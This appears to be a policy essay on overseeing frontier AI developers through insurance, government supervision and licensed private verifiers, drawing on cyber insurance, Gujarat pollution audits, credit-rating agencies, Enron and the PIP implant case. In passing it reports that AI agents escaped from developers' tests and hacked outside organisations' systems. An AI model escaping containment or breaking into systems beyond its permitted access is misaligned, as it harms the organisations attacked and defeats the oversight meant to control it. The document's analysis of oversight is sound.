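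The better part of the reply is that insurers later changed their practices. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that they came to agree on requiring certain defences, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of attack, and began to scan clients' systems continuously instead of waiting for an annual form. Many of Talesh's interviews date from 2019, when insurers were competing hard for customers, so they may describe insurers' practices at their weakest. But as late as 2025, Schwarcz and Wolff reported that many insurers used questionnaires to avoid annoying clients, and Talesh's interviewees doubted that scans from outside revealed much. Settling the matter would require comparing breaches at companies whose insurers imposed the new requirements with breaches at similar companies whose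 insurers did not.

Trout also argues that crude pricing is better than none. If premiums rise with the scale of a developer's business, the developer may hesitate to expand, which could slow a reckless race. But such premiums give the developer no reason to make the model itself safer.

Insurers may still cover AI. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the market to grow much as cyber insurance did, into a business they put at $16.5 billion in the United States. But a line of insurance can grow and compensate many victims without preventing much harm.

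### Why AI may be harder to insure well

Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers could handle some AI risks, such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are hard to hide and may be common enough to produce good data. Many other harms are harder to see. If a criminal uses an AI system to write malicious software, neither the victim nor the insurer may ever know that AI was involved. Models also change quickly, there is little agreement on which safeguards work, and few insurers employ people who could judge them. Since thousands of businesses rely on the same few models, one fault could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's clients at once.

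But they also cite an IBM survey that suggests insurers could help. In it, 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no proper controls on who could use their AI systems. An insurer could ask for such controls without much expertise. It is less certain how much good the controls would do, since companies that escaped a breach may have lacked them too.

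Trout adds that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply to see how it fails, which nobody can do with a nuclear reactor. A tenth of the premium that Trout estimates for $2 billion of cover for a frontier developer would also pay for far more inspection than a small business's entire $20,000 cyber premium could. The lesson about expense therefore applies poorly to a handful of very large clients, but the lessons about competition and secrecy apply better, because an insurer would be even more anxious about losing one of those clients.

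### A public authority that does its own checking

A public authority could instead set the duties and check compliance itself. Courts do this with defendants in states such as Kentucky that have banned commercial bail. A judge sets the conditions of release, pretrial officers keep in touch with the defendant, and the judge decides what to do about a breach. Officers lose no money if a defendant disappears, so their reason to monitor has to come from the job. The supervised-release experiment described earlier suggests that this can work if the office has more staff than Dallas County's did in 2008.

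The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a detailed version of public supervision for AI in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026. The rules would cover only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have begun training a model using 10²⁶ calculations, a scale that only the largest training runs reach. Each developer would publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks.

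Government examiners would then check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Some would test the models. A permanent team, modelled on those the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks, would inspect the company's practices, including how it uses unreleased models. Private verifiers might eventually help check whether the developer follows its framework, but only the government would ever judge whether the framework is good enough.

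If the examiners found a severe and imminent danger, senior officials could order the developer to stop. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. An insurer's nearest equivalent is to withdraw cover, which stops a developer only if the law requires insurance.

### Powers that governments acquired in 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million.

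The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers think that a research exemption puts such tests outside the law. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a finished model but would have less power over the experiments in which these accidents happened.

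The United States has intervened more forcefully, with less law behind it. An executive order in June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but stated that it was not creating a licence. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in all but name. ARI says that the administration regularly blocks releases on criteria it has not specified, and in November The Information reported that officials were refusing to release details of the testing framework. An American developer may therefore not know what it has to do to satisfy the government.

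In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which describes a more formal system that remains a proposal. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block training runs it judged too risky, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Power over training matters because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release.

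California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff welcome this but note that the Act caps penalties at $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A company that stood to gain more than $1 million by ignoring the law would need another reason to obey it.

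### The same tests for a public supervisor

Expertise is a problem for governments too. Trout describes a 1981 study that used nuclear insurers' premiums to work out how often the insurers expected a serious accident. The premiums implied about one in every 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government report at the time had estimated one in 20,000. Later accident records showed that the insurers were much closer, although they had almost no losses to learn from. Having money at stake seems to have made them suitably cautious, and this is the best evidence against leaving the assessment of rare disasters to officials alone.

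Ben-Shahar and Logue would add that officials earn no more for being right. Governments also have to hire from the same small pool of specialists as developers do. ARI proposes special rules on hiring and pay, like those of a national laboratory, but an agency would still depend on Congress for funding.

Political pressure is a danger more particular to governments. An administration that can stop a release on unpublished grounds can use that power to punish a company it dislikes or favour one it likes, and outsiders could not easily tell this from a safety decision. ARI proposes published standards and a quick hearing before a judge as remedies. The judge would need access to technical evidence and expert help to understand it.

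Companies can also capture the public agencies that supervise them. Developers hold most of the information and help write the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only after proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's later, tougher plan "regulatory capture" too. A company's support for a rule is a reason to have others draft it, though that support doesn't prove the rule serves the company. ARI would let developers submit evidence on safety standards but leave the decisions to the regulator.

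Several of the objections to insurers therefore apply to any overseer, while others arise from selling a service to the company under inspection.

| Difficulty | Private insurer | Public supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Few past accidents to learn from | Yes | Yes, but it can require reports |
| Little agreement on which safeguards work | Yes | Yes |
| Developers have more information and expertise | Yes | Yes |
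| A strict overseer loses customers | Yes, unless it has a monopoly | No, though a developer might move abroad |
| It can exclude the worst dangers from its promise | Yes, where the law allows | No, but a statute may leave gaps |
| It saves money when a client hides its faults | Yes | No, though it may want to hide its own |
| Politicians can direct its decisions | Mostly indirectly | Yes |
| It loses nothing by misjudging a risk | Only beyond its policy limit | Yes, apart from its reputation |

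Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators would struggle with many of the questions that cyber insurers failed to answer. They still support regulation, largely because regulators can demand information. Congress did not require reports of major cyber incidents until 2022, twenty years after California passed its first data breach law, and Schwarcz and Wolff think an earlier federal requirement would have left both insurers and officials much better informed. Trout agrees that AI developers should have to disclose more, because an insurer has less to gain from hiring lawyers to hide an accident if the client must report it anyway.

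## The case for licensed auditors

Insurers and public agencies may both struggle to find people who understand AI. Some proposals instead rely on private specialist firms licensed by the government, which could match industry pay for engineers. Such a firm would have reason to be careful because it could lose its licence and reputation over a bad judgement.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Anthropic is among the companies the plan would regulate.

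Hadfield and Clark complain that existing rules on AI are vague, while other safety rules are exact. In Canada, for instance, a soft toy fails if its fabric catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. European and American frameworks call for AI that is fair or robust but give no comparable test. Governments leave much of the detail to private standards bodies, whose committees consist largely of engineers from the companies that will follow the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen such standards, under a licence that forbade sharing copies.

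In their plan, the government would decide what outcome it wants, as a number or a principle. For self-driving cars, it might set a maximum accident rate. It would then license several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve the outcome. Every company in the field would have to hire one of them, but could choose which and could switch later. The private regulators would write the technical requirements, check compliance and, with the government's authority, collect fines. The government would audit their results and could suspend or revoke the licence of any that fell short.

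The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because the licence would hold them all to the same outcome. A firm could win clients by finding a cheaper way to run a test, but it would risk its licence if it made the test easier. Hadfield and Clark expect the profits to draw engineers and investors into safety work, which by one estimate made up only 2% of AI research in 2024. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a developer would not need a separate inspection in each.

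One of their examples is the danger that somebody uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find out how its safeguards fail. A panel of experts would grant the licences, at first using a broad test, such as whether the company's work justifies "high confidence" that the model would not help terrorists make such weapons. The panel would re-examine the companies often and adopt more specific measures as it learned more. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which developers already hire, could grow to meet the demand.

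The plan depends on the government being able to tell good red-teaming from bad. The attacks that a good tester prevents can't be counted the way car crashes can, so the panel would have to judge the testers' methods, and would need much the same expertise as the testers. Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still have to recruit technical staff, though perhaps fewer.

The plan also suits frontier AI less well than industries with more companies. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. But there are so few frontier developers that the government might have just as many regulators to supervise. Hadfield and Clark doubt that two or three developers could support a competitive market of regulators. They also warn that the plan fails if governments neglect their part, as happened with credit-rating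 agencies before 2008 and with Boeing's 737 MAX, whose federal overseer was badly underfunded.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Ball objects to making developers liable when customers misuse their models. If a swindler defrauds thousands of people by telephone, the victims cannot sue the phone company, and intelligence has many more uses than a telephone. Ball also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived.

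Under this plan, a legislature would create a commission to license private certifiers. The certifiers would publish technical standards for safety and security, and a developer could opt into yearly audits by one of them. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm caused by other people misusing its models. A developer would lose this protection if it broke the certifier's rules, or if it acted deceitfully, recklessly or with gross negligence.

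The protection would not cover a developer's own use of its models. If OpenAI had held such a certificate in July 2026, Hugging Face could still have sued over the agents that escaped OpenAI's test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Ball expects some developers to look for the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball's proposal would let the commission revoke the licence of any certifier it finds negligent, and every developer approved by that certifier would then lose its protection. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers that also approve careless ones.

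Revoking certifiers' licences might work if there were many certifiers, each with a few clients. With frontier AI, one certifier might cover half the industry, and revoking its licence would expose several companies to lawsuits because of a failure at one. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument and would reserve it for serious misconduct. But if developers believe the commission will not dare to use it, they have little reason to avoid a lenient certifier.

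Ball also offers weaker forms of protection. The protection could stop applying once an incident caused more than, say, $500 million of property damage, or a certificate could create only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. Either would leave more of the risk of a catastrophe with the developer.

### What legislators have adopted

Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, has promoted a similar idea to legislators under the name "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the state's bill.

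That bill became much narrower as it moved through the legislature. According to an analysis of the March 2025 version, California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), certification by a private body would have given civil immunity for harm that an AI model caused. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no immunity and doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. It requires a state agency to publish criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. In a lawsuit against a developer, the fact that it had an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

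The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) goes a little further. It sets up a voluntary pilot with no more than five IVOs, running from July 2027 to June 2030. A developer can use its certificate as evidence when a private person sues over an injury or damaged property, if the certificate covers that kind of harm. It cannot use the certificate against the state's attorney general. It also loses the benefit if it misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. The state can drop an IVO if a serious flaw in its methods allows a model it verified to cause the harm the IVO was meant to prevent.

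Virginia has only commissioned a study. The General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directed a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible and, if so, how the state might license them.

The federal *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO within a year of the first suitable one getting its licence. The requirement would cover companies that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need a simpler annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

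| Law or bill | Must developers hire a verifier? | Who chooses it | Legal effect of a good report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | No | The developer, which may also pay | Evidence in a lawsuit, but not conclusive | Law since September; criteria due by January 2028 |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | No | The developer, from up to five | Evidence in some private lawsuits only | Law since May; pilot starts July 2027 |
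| Virginia | No | Not decided | None | Law since April; study was due on 1 November |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Yes, the largest | The developer, from those with a licence | No immunity for the developer; near-immunity for the verifier | Bill; went to House committees in July |

Neither Connecticut nor the federal bill follows Hadfield and Clark's main principle, that governments should set the outcomes. In Connecticut, an organisation applying to be an IVO proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own measures, and the state decides whether to approve them. The federal bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, but each IVO proposes the benchmarks for judging this. How much danger the public should accept in return for useful AI is a political question, and private firms would decide much of it.

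The federal bill has better rules for reporting a verifier's findings. An IVO would report at least every six months and send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to get them softened before the government saw them. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to stop using the model.

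A certificate's value also depends on how much the auditor saw. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". They range from a short audit with limited access to continuous checking that could catch a developer trying to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommends the lowest level as a starting point for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

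Neither California nor Connecticut grades audits in this way, so the certificate a developer shows a jury could rest on a week of interviews or on months of testing. The federal bill would give IVOs access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and require them to disclose any serious limits on that access.

### What a verifier stands to lose

None of these verifiers is a surety, because none would owe victims anything merely for approving the model that hurt them. In Connecticut, the certificate may even help the developer defeat a victim's claim. Under Ball's plan, victims of a customer's misuse could not sue the developer, and a negligent certifier would lose its licence.

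The federal bill would explicitly shield an IVO from any lawsuit over a catastrophe involving a model that it had assessed while licensed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Nobody could sue the IVO over property losses alone, however large, or over injuries caused by a merely careless audit. The sponsors' published summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), leaves out this immunity. The bill also forbids IVOs to knowingly misrepresent their findings, but the fines in the same section apply only to developers.

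That leaves the licence, which could be valuable. Suppose a verifier has three clients, each of which brings in $4 million of profit a year, and expects to keep them for ten years. Its licence is then worth $120 million. Suppose it also finds a serious fault at one client, and there is a 25% chance that the client will leave if it reports the fault. Reporting therefore costs it $10 million on average, a quarter of that client's $40 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 2% chance that the fault leads to a disaster and the government revokes its licence. That costs it $2.4 million on average, so the verifier does better by keeping quiet.

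These figures are invented, but the result would be similar for any danger that is serious and unlikely. It depends on the chance that someone discovers the omission before a disaster occurs. If government inspectors had a 10% chance of finding the omission and revoking the licence, the expected cost of keeping quiet would be at least $12 million, and the verifier would do better to report the danger. A licence can therefore discipline verifiers without any financial liability, but only if the government regularly repeats some of their work.

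The federal bill would help here by letting the government order a fresh assessment to check an earlier one. It would also require the government to revoke an IVO's licence when models the IVO verified turn out not to be acceptably safe. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer ignored, so it would have a good reason to report problems in writing.

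Reputation might also keep verifiers honest. Ball notes that developers need a good reputation to sell AI to large companies, especially in regulated industries, and those customers might come to distrust certificates from a lenient verifier. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball has also been a fellow, supports the federal bill partly because each verifier would build up a track record. That record would show whether a verifier's reports were thorough and its staff competent but, like an insurer's early profits, it would show much less about whether the verifier was right about rare catastrophes.

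### Making the auditor pay

Lawyers have debated for decades whether to make such third parties liable. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the law professor Reinier Kraakman examined people who can prevent wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate with it, such as an accountant who will not sign a company's accounts. Kraakman argued that making these gatekeepers liable is worthwhile only if ordinary penalties have failed to deter the wrongdoer and the gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to refuse. They must also be able to detect the wrongdoing at a reasonable cost, and their refusal must stop the wrongdoer from going ahead with someone else's help.

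Frontier developers might meet the first two conditions, but the last is a problem for the schemes above. A developer in California or Connecticut can release a model without any certificate. Even under the federal bill, a bad report would not block a release, because only the Secretary of Commerce could do that. Liability would therefore give an IVO a reason to find and report faults, but not the power to stop a release.

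After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, two other law professors proposed ways to hold gatekeepers liable without bankrupting them. Frank Partnoy suggested that gatekeepers should owe a share of whatever a client had to pay for securities fraud, however careful they had been. The gatekeeper and client would agree on the percentage, subject to a legal minimum, so the gatekeeper would act partly as an insurer. John Coffee also favoured stricter liability but wanted to cap it at a multiple of the fees the gatekeeper had recently earned from the client.

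The two proposals would affect an AI auditor very differently. Suppose the auditor charges a developer $10 million a year, and the law sets either a cap of ten times that fee or a 2% share.

| Developer's liability | Most the auditor would owe with the cap | What it would owe with the share |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | $2 million |
| $2 billion | $100 million | $40 million |
| $50 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |

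Coffee's cap has the same weakness as an insurer's policy limit, because it gives the auditor no extra reason to prevent the largest accidents. Partnoy's share grows with the harm, so it suits catastrophes better, until it exceeds what the auditor can pay. A small specialist firm could not pay $1 billion without its own insurance or a wealthy parent company.

Neither would give the verifier in the earlier example much more reason to report. If the disaster had a 2% chance of happening and would cause $2 billion of harm, the share would add $800,000 to the average cost of keeping quiet and the cap would add at most $2 million. Reporting would still cost the verifier $10 million. A larger share would help, but at these odds the government's inspections would do far more.

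Partnoy's formula would also fail if combined with Ball's legal protection. If a certificate prevents victims from suing the developer for misuse, the developer owes them nothing, so the auditor's 2% share is also zero. A legislature that wanted both would have to base the auditor's share on the harm itself.

### The certifier of PIP's breast implants

A medical fraud gave Europe an unplanned test of holding a certifier liable. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. When French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. The company collapsed, so many of the women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that had certified it.

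European law let a manufacturer choose and pay a private certifier to review the product's design and the company's quality control system. TÜV Rheinland's approval allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its implants and sell them across Europe, but it did not certify that each implant was safe. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory several times but did not test the implants or go through the company's purchasing records. PIP's staff knew when the auditors were coming and hid the unapproved silicone.

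A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to investigate only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court let each country decide when a certifier should compensate patients, and Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year.

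French courts were more sympathetic, but took years to agree. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed this in 2015. In 2017 the Toulon court ordered the certifier to make provisional payments of €3,000 each to about 20,000 women, or €60 million in all. France's highest court set aside the 2015 reversal in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent in 2021.

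PIP's insurance policy covered only women who had their operations in France, so it was little help to patients elsewhere. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that the EU's ban on discrimination by nationality did not prevent this restriction.

The French cases show that a court can hold a certifier responsible even when its client deceived it. But the Paris ruling came eleven years after the fraud was discovered, and women with the same implant could get different rulings in different countries. A certifier deciding in 2005 whether to pay for a surprise visit could hardly have estimated how much liability the visit might spare it. Legislators who want liability to influence AI auditors would do better to specify in advance what an auditor must check and how much it would owe for failing to.

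### The side effects of liability

Too much liability could leave nobody willing to do the work. Ball writes that uncertainty about lawsuits in the 1980s left American vaccine makers, day-care centres and even town governments unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. A new firm of thirty engineers would be foolish to accept unlimited liability for a frontier model, whatever the fee. IAPP's *A view from DC* reported that an earlier draft of the federal bill also shielded IVOs from liability, so the drafters seem to have had this problem in mind from early on.

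This is a good argument for limiting what an auditor can owe, but it does not justify near-total immunity. If liability for carelessness were capped at ten times the audit fee, an auditor would know the most it could lose and could probably insure against it. The large companies that already sell certification might accept such a cap more readily than a startup would. A law with a cap might therefore produce fewer but better-funded verifiers, which would weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark want.

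Liability could also make audits narrower. An auditor that fears a lawsuit has a reason to run the same tests as everyone else, keep its records in order, and avoid looking for new dangers that it might later be accused of missing. TÜV Rheinland won in Germany because the law had not required it to do the checks that might have exposed PIP. Lawyers might also advise AI auditors to write less down, as they advised cyberattack investigators.

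Immunity does not remove this temptation, however. Under the federal bill, an IVO that complied with its legal obligations and the government's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct, so it too would be safest following the official list. Strict liability like Partnoy's proposal would create less of this temptation, because an auditor that must pay its share however careful it was gains nothing from well-kept paperwork and saves money only if it prevents the accident.

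## Who chooses and pays the guarantor

An auditor that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to look for faults, but it also has a reason to overlook them if the developer can replace it next year. Weil expects that a guarantor with enough money at stake will stay honest even when the developer chooses it. The alternative is to prevent the developer from choosing its guarantor, whether or not the guarantor has money at stake.

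### When clearing an unsafe client pays

A guarantor is tempted to clear an unsafe client when the future fees it would lose by refusing exceed the added loss it expects from clearing. Let *F* be the profit it expects to make from the client in future, and *q* the chance that the client leaves after a refusal. Let *S* be what the guarantor would owe after an accident, and *d* the amount by which clearing the client raises the chance of one. The guarantor is tempted when

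*qF* > *dS*.

Suppose a guarantor makes $6 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the client for five years, so *F* is $30 million. The guarantor finds that a new model has weak safeguards. If it refuses to clear the model, the developer will certainly leave. If it clears the model, the chance of a $2 billion accident rises by two percentage points.

| What the guarantor would owe | Expected loss from clearing | Profit lost by refusing | Tempted to clear? |
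|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | $30 million | Yes |
| $500 million | $10 million | $30 million | Yes |
| $2 billion | $40 million | $30 million | No |

Liability can therefore remove the temptation, but in this case only if the guarantor would owe more than $1.5 billion and judges the danger correctly. The two percentage points are somebody's opinion, unlike the $30 million, which is easy to see in the accounts. Even the guarantor with $2 billion at stake will clear the model if its staff persuade themselves that the figure is one point, because its expected loss then falls to $20 million.

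If the law prevents the developer from leaving its auditor, the auditor loses nothing by refusing to clear a dangerous model. Even an auditor with no liability therefore has no reason to clear one, although it may still monitor too little.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

The best test of these incentives comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to have a yearly audit by a private firm, which measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. The factories originally chose and paid the auditors. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify it for false reports. But plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, while taking and testing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors had probably not taken all the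 readings they reported.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new arrangement, in which they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, whatever the auditor reported. Technicians from engineering colleges then repeated a fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy, paying about $1,050 per audit to the more accurate half of the auditors and $700 to the least accurate quarter.

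Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the technicians who repeated the checks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%.

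In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a plant in the new system than at one in the old. The improvement therefore came mainly from the incentives, not from recruiting more honest auditors. This result also counts against the view, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, that auditors deeply involved with their clients cannot be impartial whatever the incentives.

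Plants in the new system also polluted 28% less, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator mainly punishing extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where emissions exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they were only slightly too high. The average reduction also depends on a few extreme readings, and roughly halves when the researchers cap the top 1%. The evidence that the new system made reports more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced pollution.

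Because several changes were introduced together, we cannot tell from the experiment how much each one achieved. Duflo and colleagues argue that each needed the others. Repeat checks would do little if plants could still hire lenient auditors, and paying auditors a fixed fee from a pool would not stop plants shopping around for lenient ones. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of an honest audit. There is some evidence, though not from randomised comparisons, that money and checking both mattered. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, and those whose work had recently been rechecked became more accurate at plants in the old system too.

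The regulator later adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research, the regulator now assigns auditors at random for a predetermined fee. J-PAL reports that software has made the assignments since 2015, so neither auditors nor officials can influence them. The plants pay for the audits again, but at this fixed fee. If reports have stayed honest, letting plants choose their auditors was a greater danger than letting them pay.

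### Credit ratings before 2008

Critics of letting developers choose their verifiers usually cite the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into bonds and paid an agency to rate them. Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee investigated the two largest agencies, compared this to a sports team paying the referee. Levin (2010) reports in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* that the three main agencies doubled their combined revenue to over $6 billion a year between 2002 and 2007, mostly by rating complicated products of this kind. Of the bonds backed by high-risk "subprime" mortgages and given the top rating in 2006, 93% later fell to junk status.

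The investigators' documents show that the pursuit of repeat business influenced ratings inside the agencies. An analyst at Standard & Poor's (S&P) complained of having to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". Another wrote of one product in early 2007, "Deals likely not to perform", but S&P and Moody's both gave its safest portions the top rating. They downgraded it six months later. Bankers also pressed the agencies to remove analysts who resisted them. One lenient agency could put pressure on the rest, and the head of Moody's told staff that its competitors "went nuts" in 2004 and 2005.

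Honest error explains some of these failures. The new kinds of mortgage had little history, so nobody knew how often borrowers would default. But in July 2006 S&P adopted a model that predicted many more defaults and chose not to apply it to bonds it had already rated. Levin thought S&P didn't re-rate them because downgrades would have angered the banks and investors. Levin was making a case against the agencies, and a few damning emails are not enough to establish how many ratings the banks influenced. Duflo and colleagues cite more systematic evidence from Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

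The agencies collected these fees while facing little liability for their ratings. When a hedge fund sued over the product that the S&P analyst had doubted, the agencies dropped out of the case. Levin explained that the law did not allow private lawsuits against them even for reckless ratings. This put them close to the guarantor in the top row of the table above. The verifiers in the federal FRONTIER Act would be in a similar position, except that they would be licensed.

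### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Auditors of company accounts had much more to lose. Investors could sue them over false accounts, but this did not stop Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, from approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that concealed its debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen also had a warning in June 2001, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined it $7 million over its audits of another client, Waste Management.

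The Enron fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by shredding Enron documents. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, the firm had lost almost all its business. On the simple calculation above, a firm with so much to lose should have refused to approve the accounts.

One explanation is that the partner in charge of the audit made the decision, rather than the firm as a whole. Enron was a minor client for Andersen but a vital one for that partner and the Houston office. The partner would feel the loss of Enron's fees at once, while partners around the world would share the losses from a scandal that might never happen. Levin describes a similar attitude among bankers, one of whom answered an awkward question with "IBG-YBG", short for "I'll be gone, you'll be gone". An AI insurer would have the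 same problem if it paid underwriters a bonus as soon as they signed a frontier developer, years before any claim. It could defer the bonus, or give the decision to someone who earns nothing from the sale.

It is hard to say how much of the Enron failure came from the conflict of interest. *A proposed corporate governance reform* (Ronen, 2006) calls such conflicts a likely culprit, and that seems fair. But *Financial Statements Insurance*, a later article by Dontoh, Ronen and Sarath, describes research on auditors' independence and the quality of their work as "contradictory and inconclusive", largely because both are difficult to measure.

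Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a new body to oversee auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to clients. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

### Letting the insurer hire the auditor

In March 2002, a few months after Enron's collapse, Ronen proposed financial statement insurance in the *New York Times*. A company would buy a policy that compensates investors for losses caused by false accounts. The insurer, instead of the company, would choose and pay the auditor. The insurer would want a strict auditor because it would lose money if the auditor missed an overstatement.

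The company would also have to publish its premium and the amount of cover. If two similar companies bought $100 million of cover and one paid twice as much, investors could see which company's accounts the insurer trusted less. Managers would want a low premium, and they could get one honestly by keeping better accounts.

Dontoh and colleagues support this with a mathematical model of companies trying to raise money from investors who cannot tell good accounts from bad. When the company pays the auditor and managers gain enough from raising the money, every company chooses the lowest quality of accounts. Investors then fund some bad companies and turn away some good ones. Financial statement insurance makes it easier for investors to tell good companies from bad. The result depends on the model's assumptions, including that an insurer at least covers its expected costs on each policy.

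No company appears to have used the scheme, so there is no evidence of how insurers would behave in practice. In December 2014 *The Economist* called it the "most elegant solution" to the conflict of interest but still described it as a suggestion, in an extract republished as NYU Stern's *Prof. Joshua Ronen on accounting reform* (2014).

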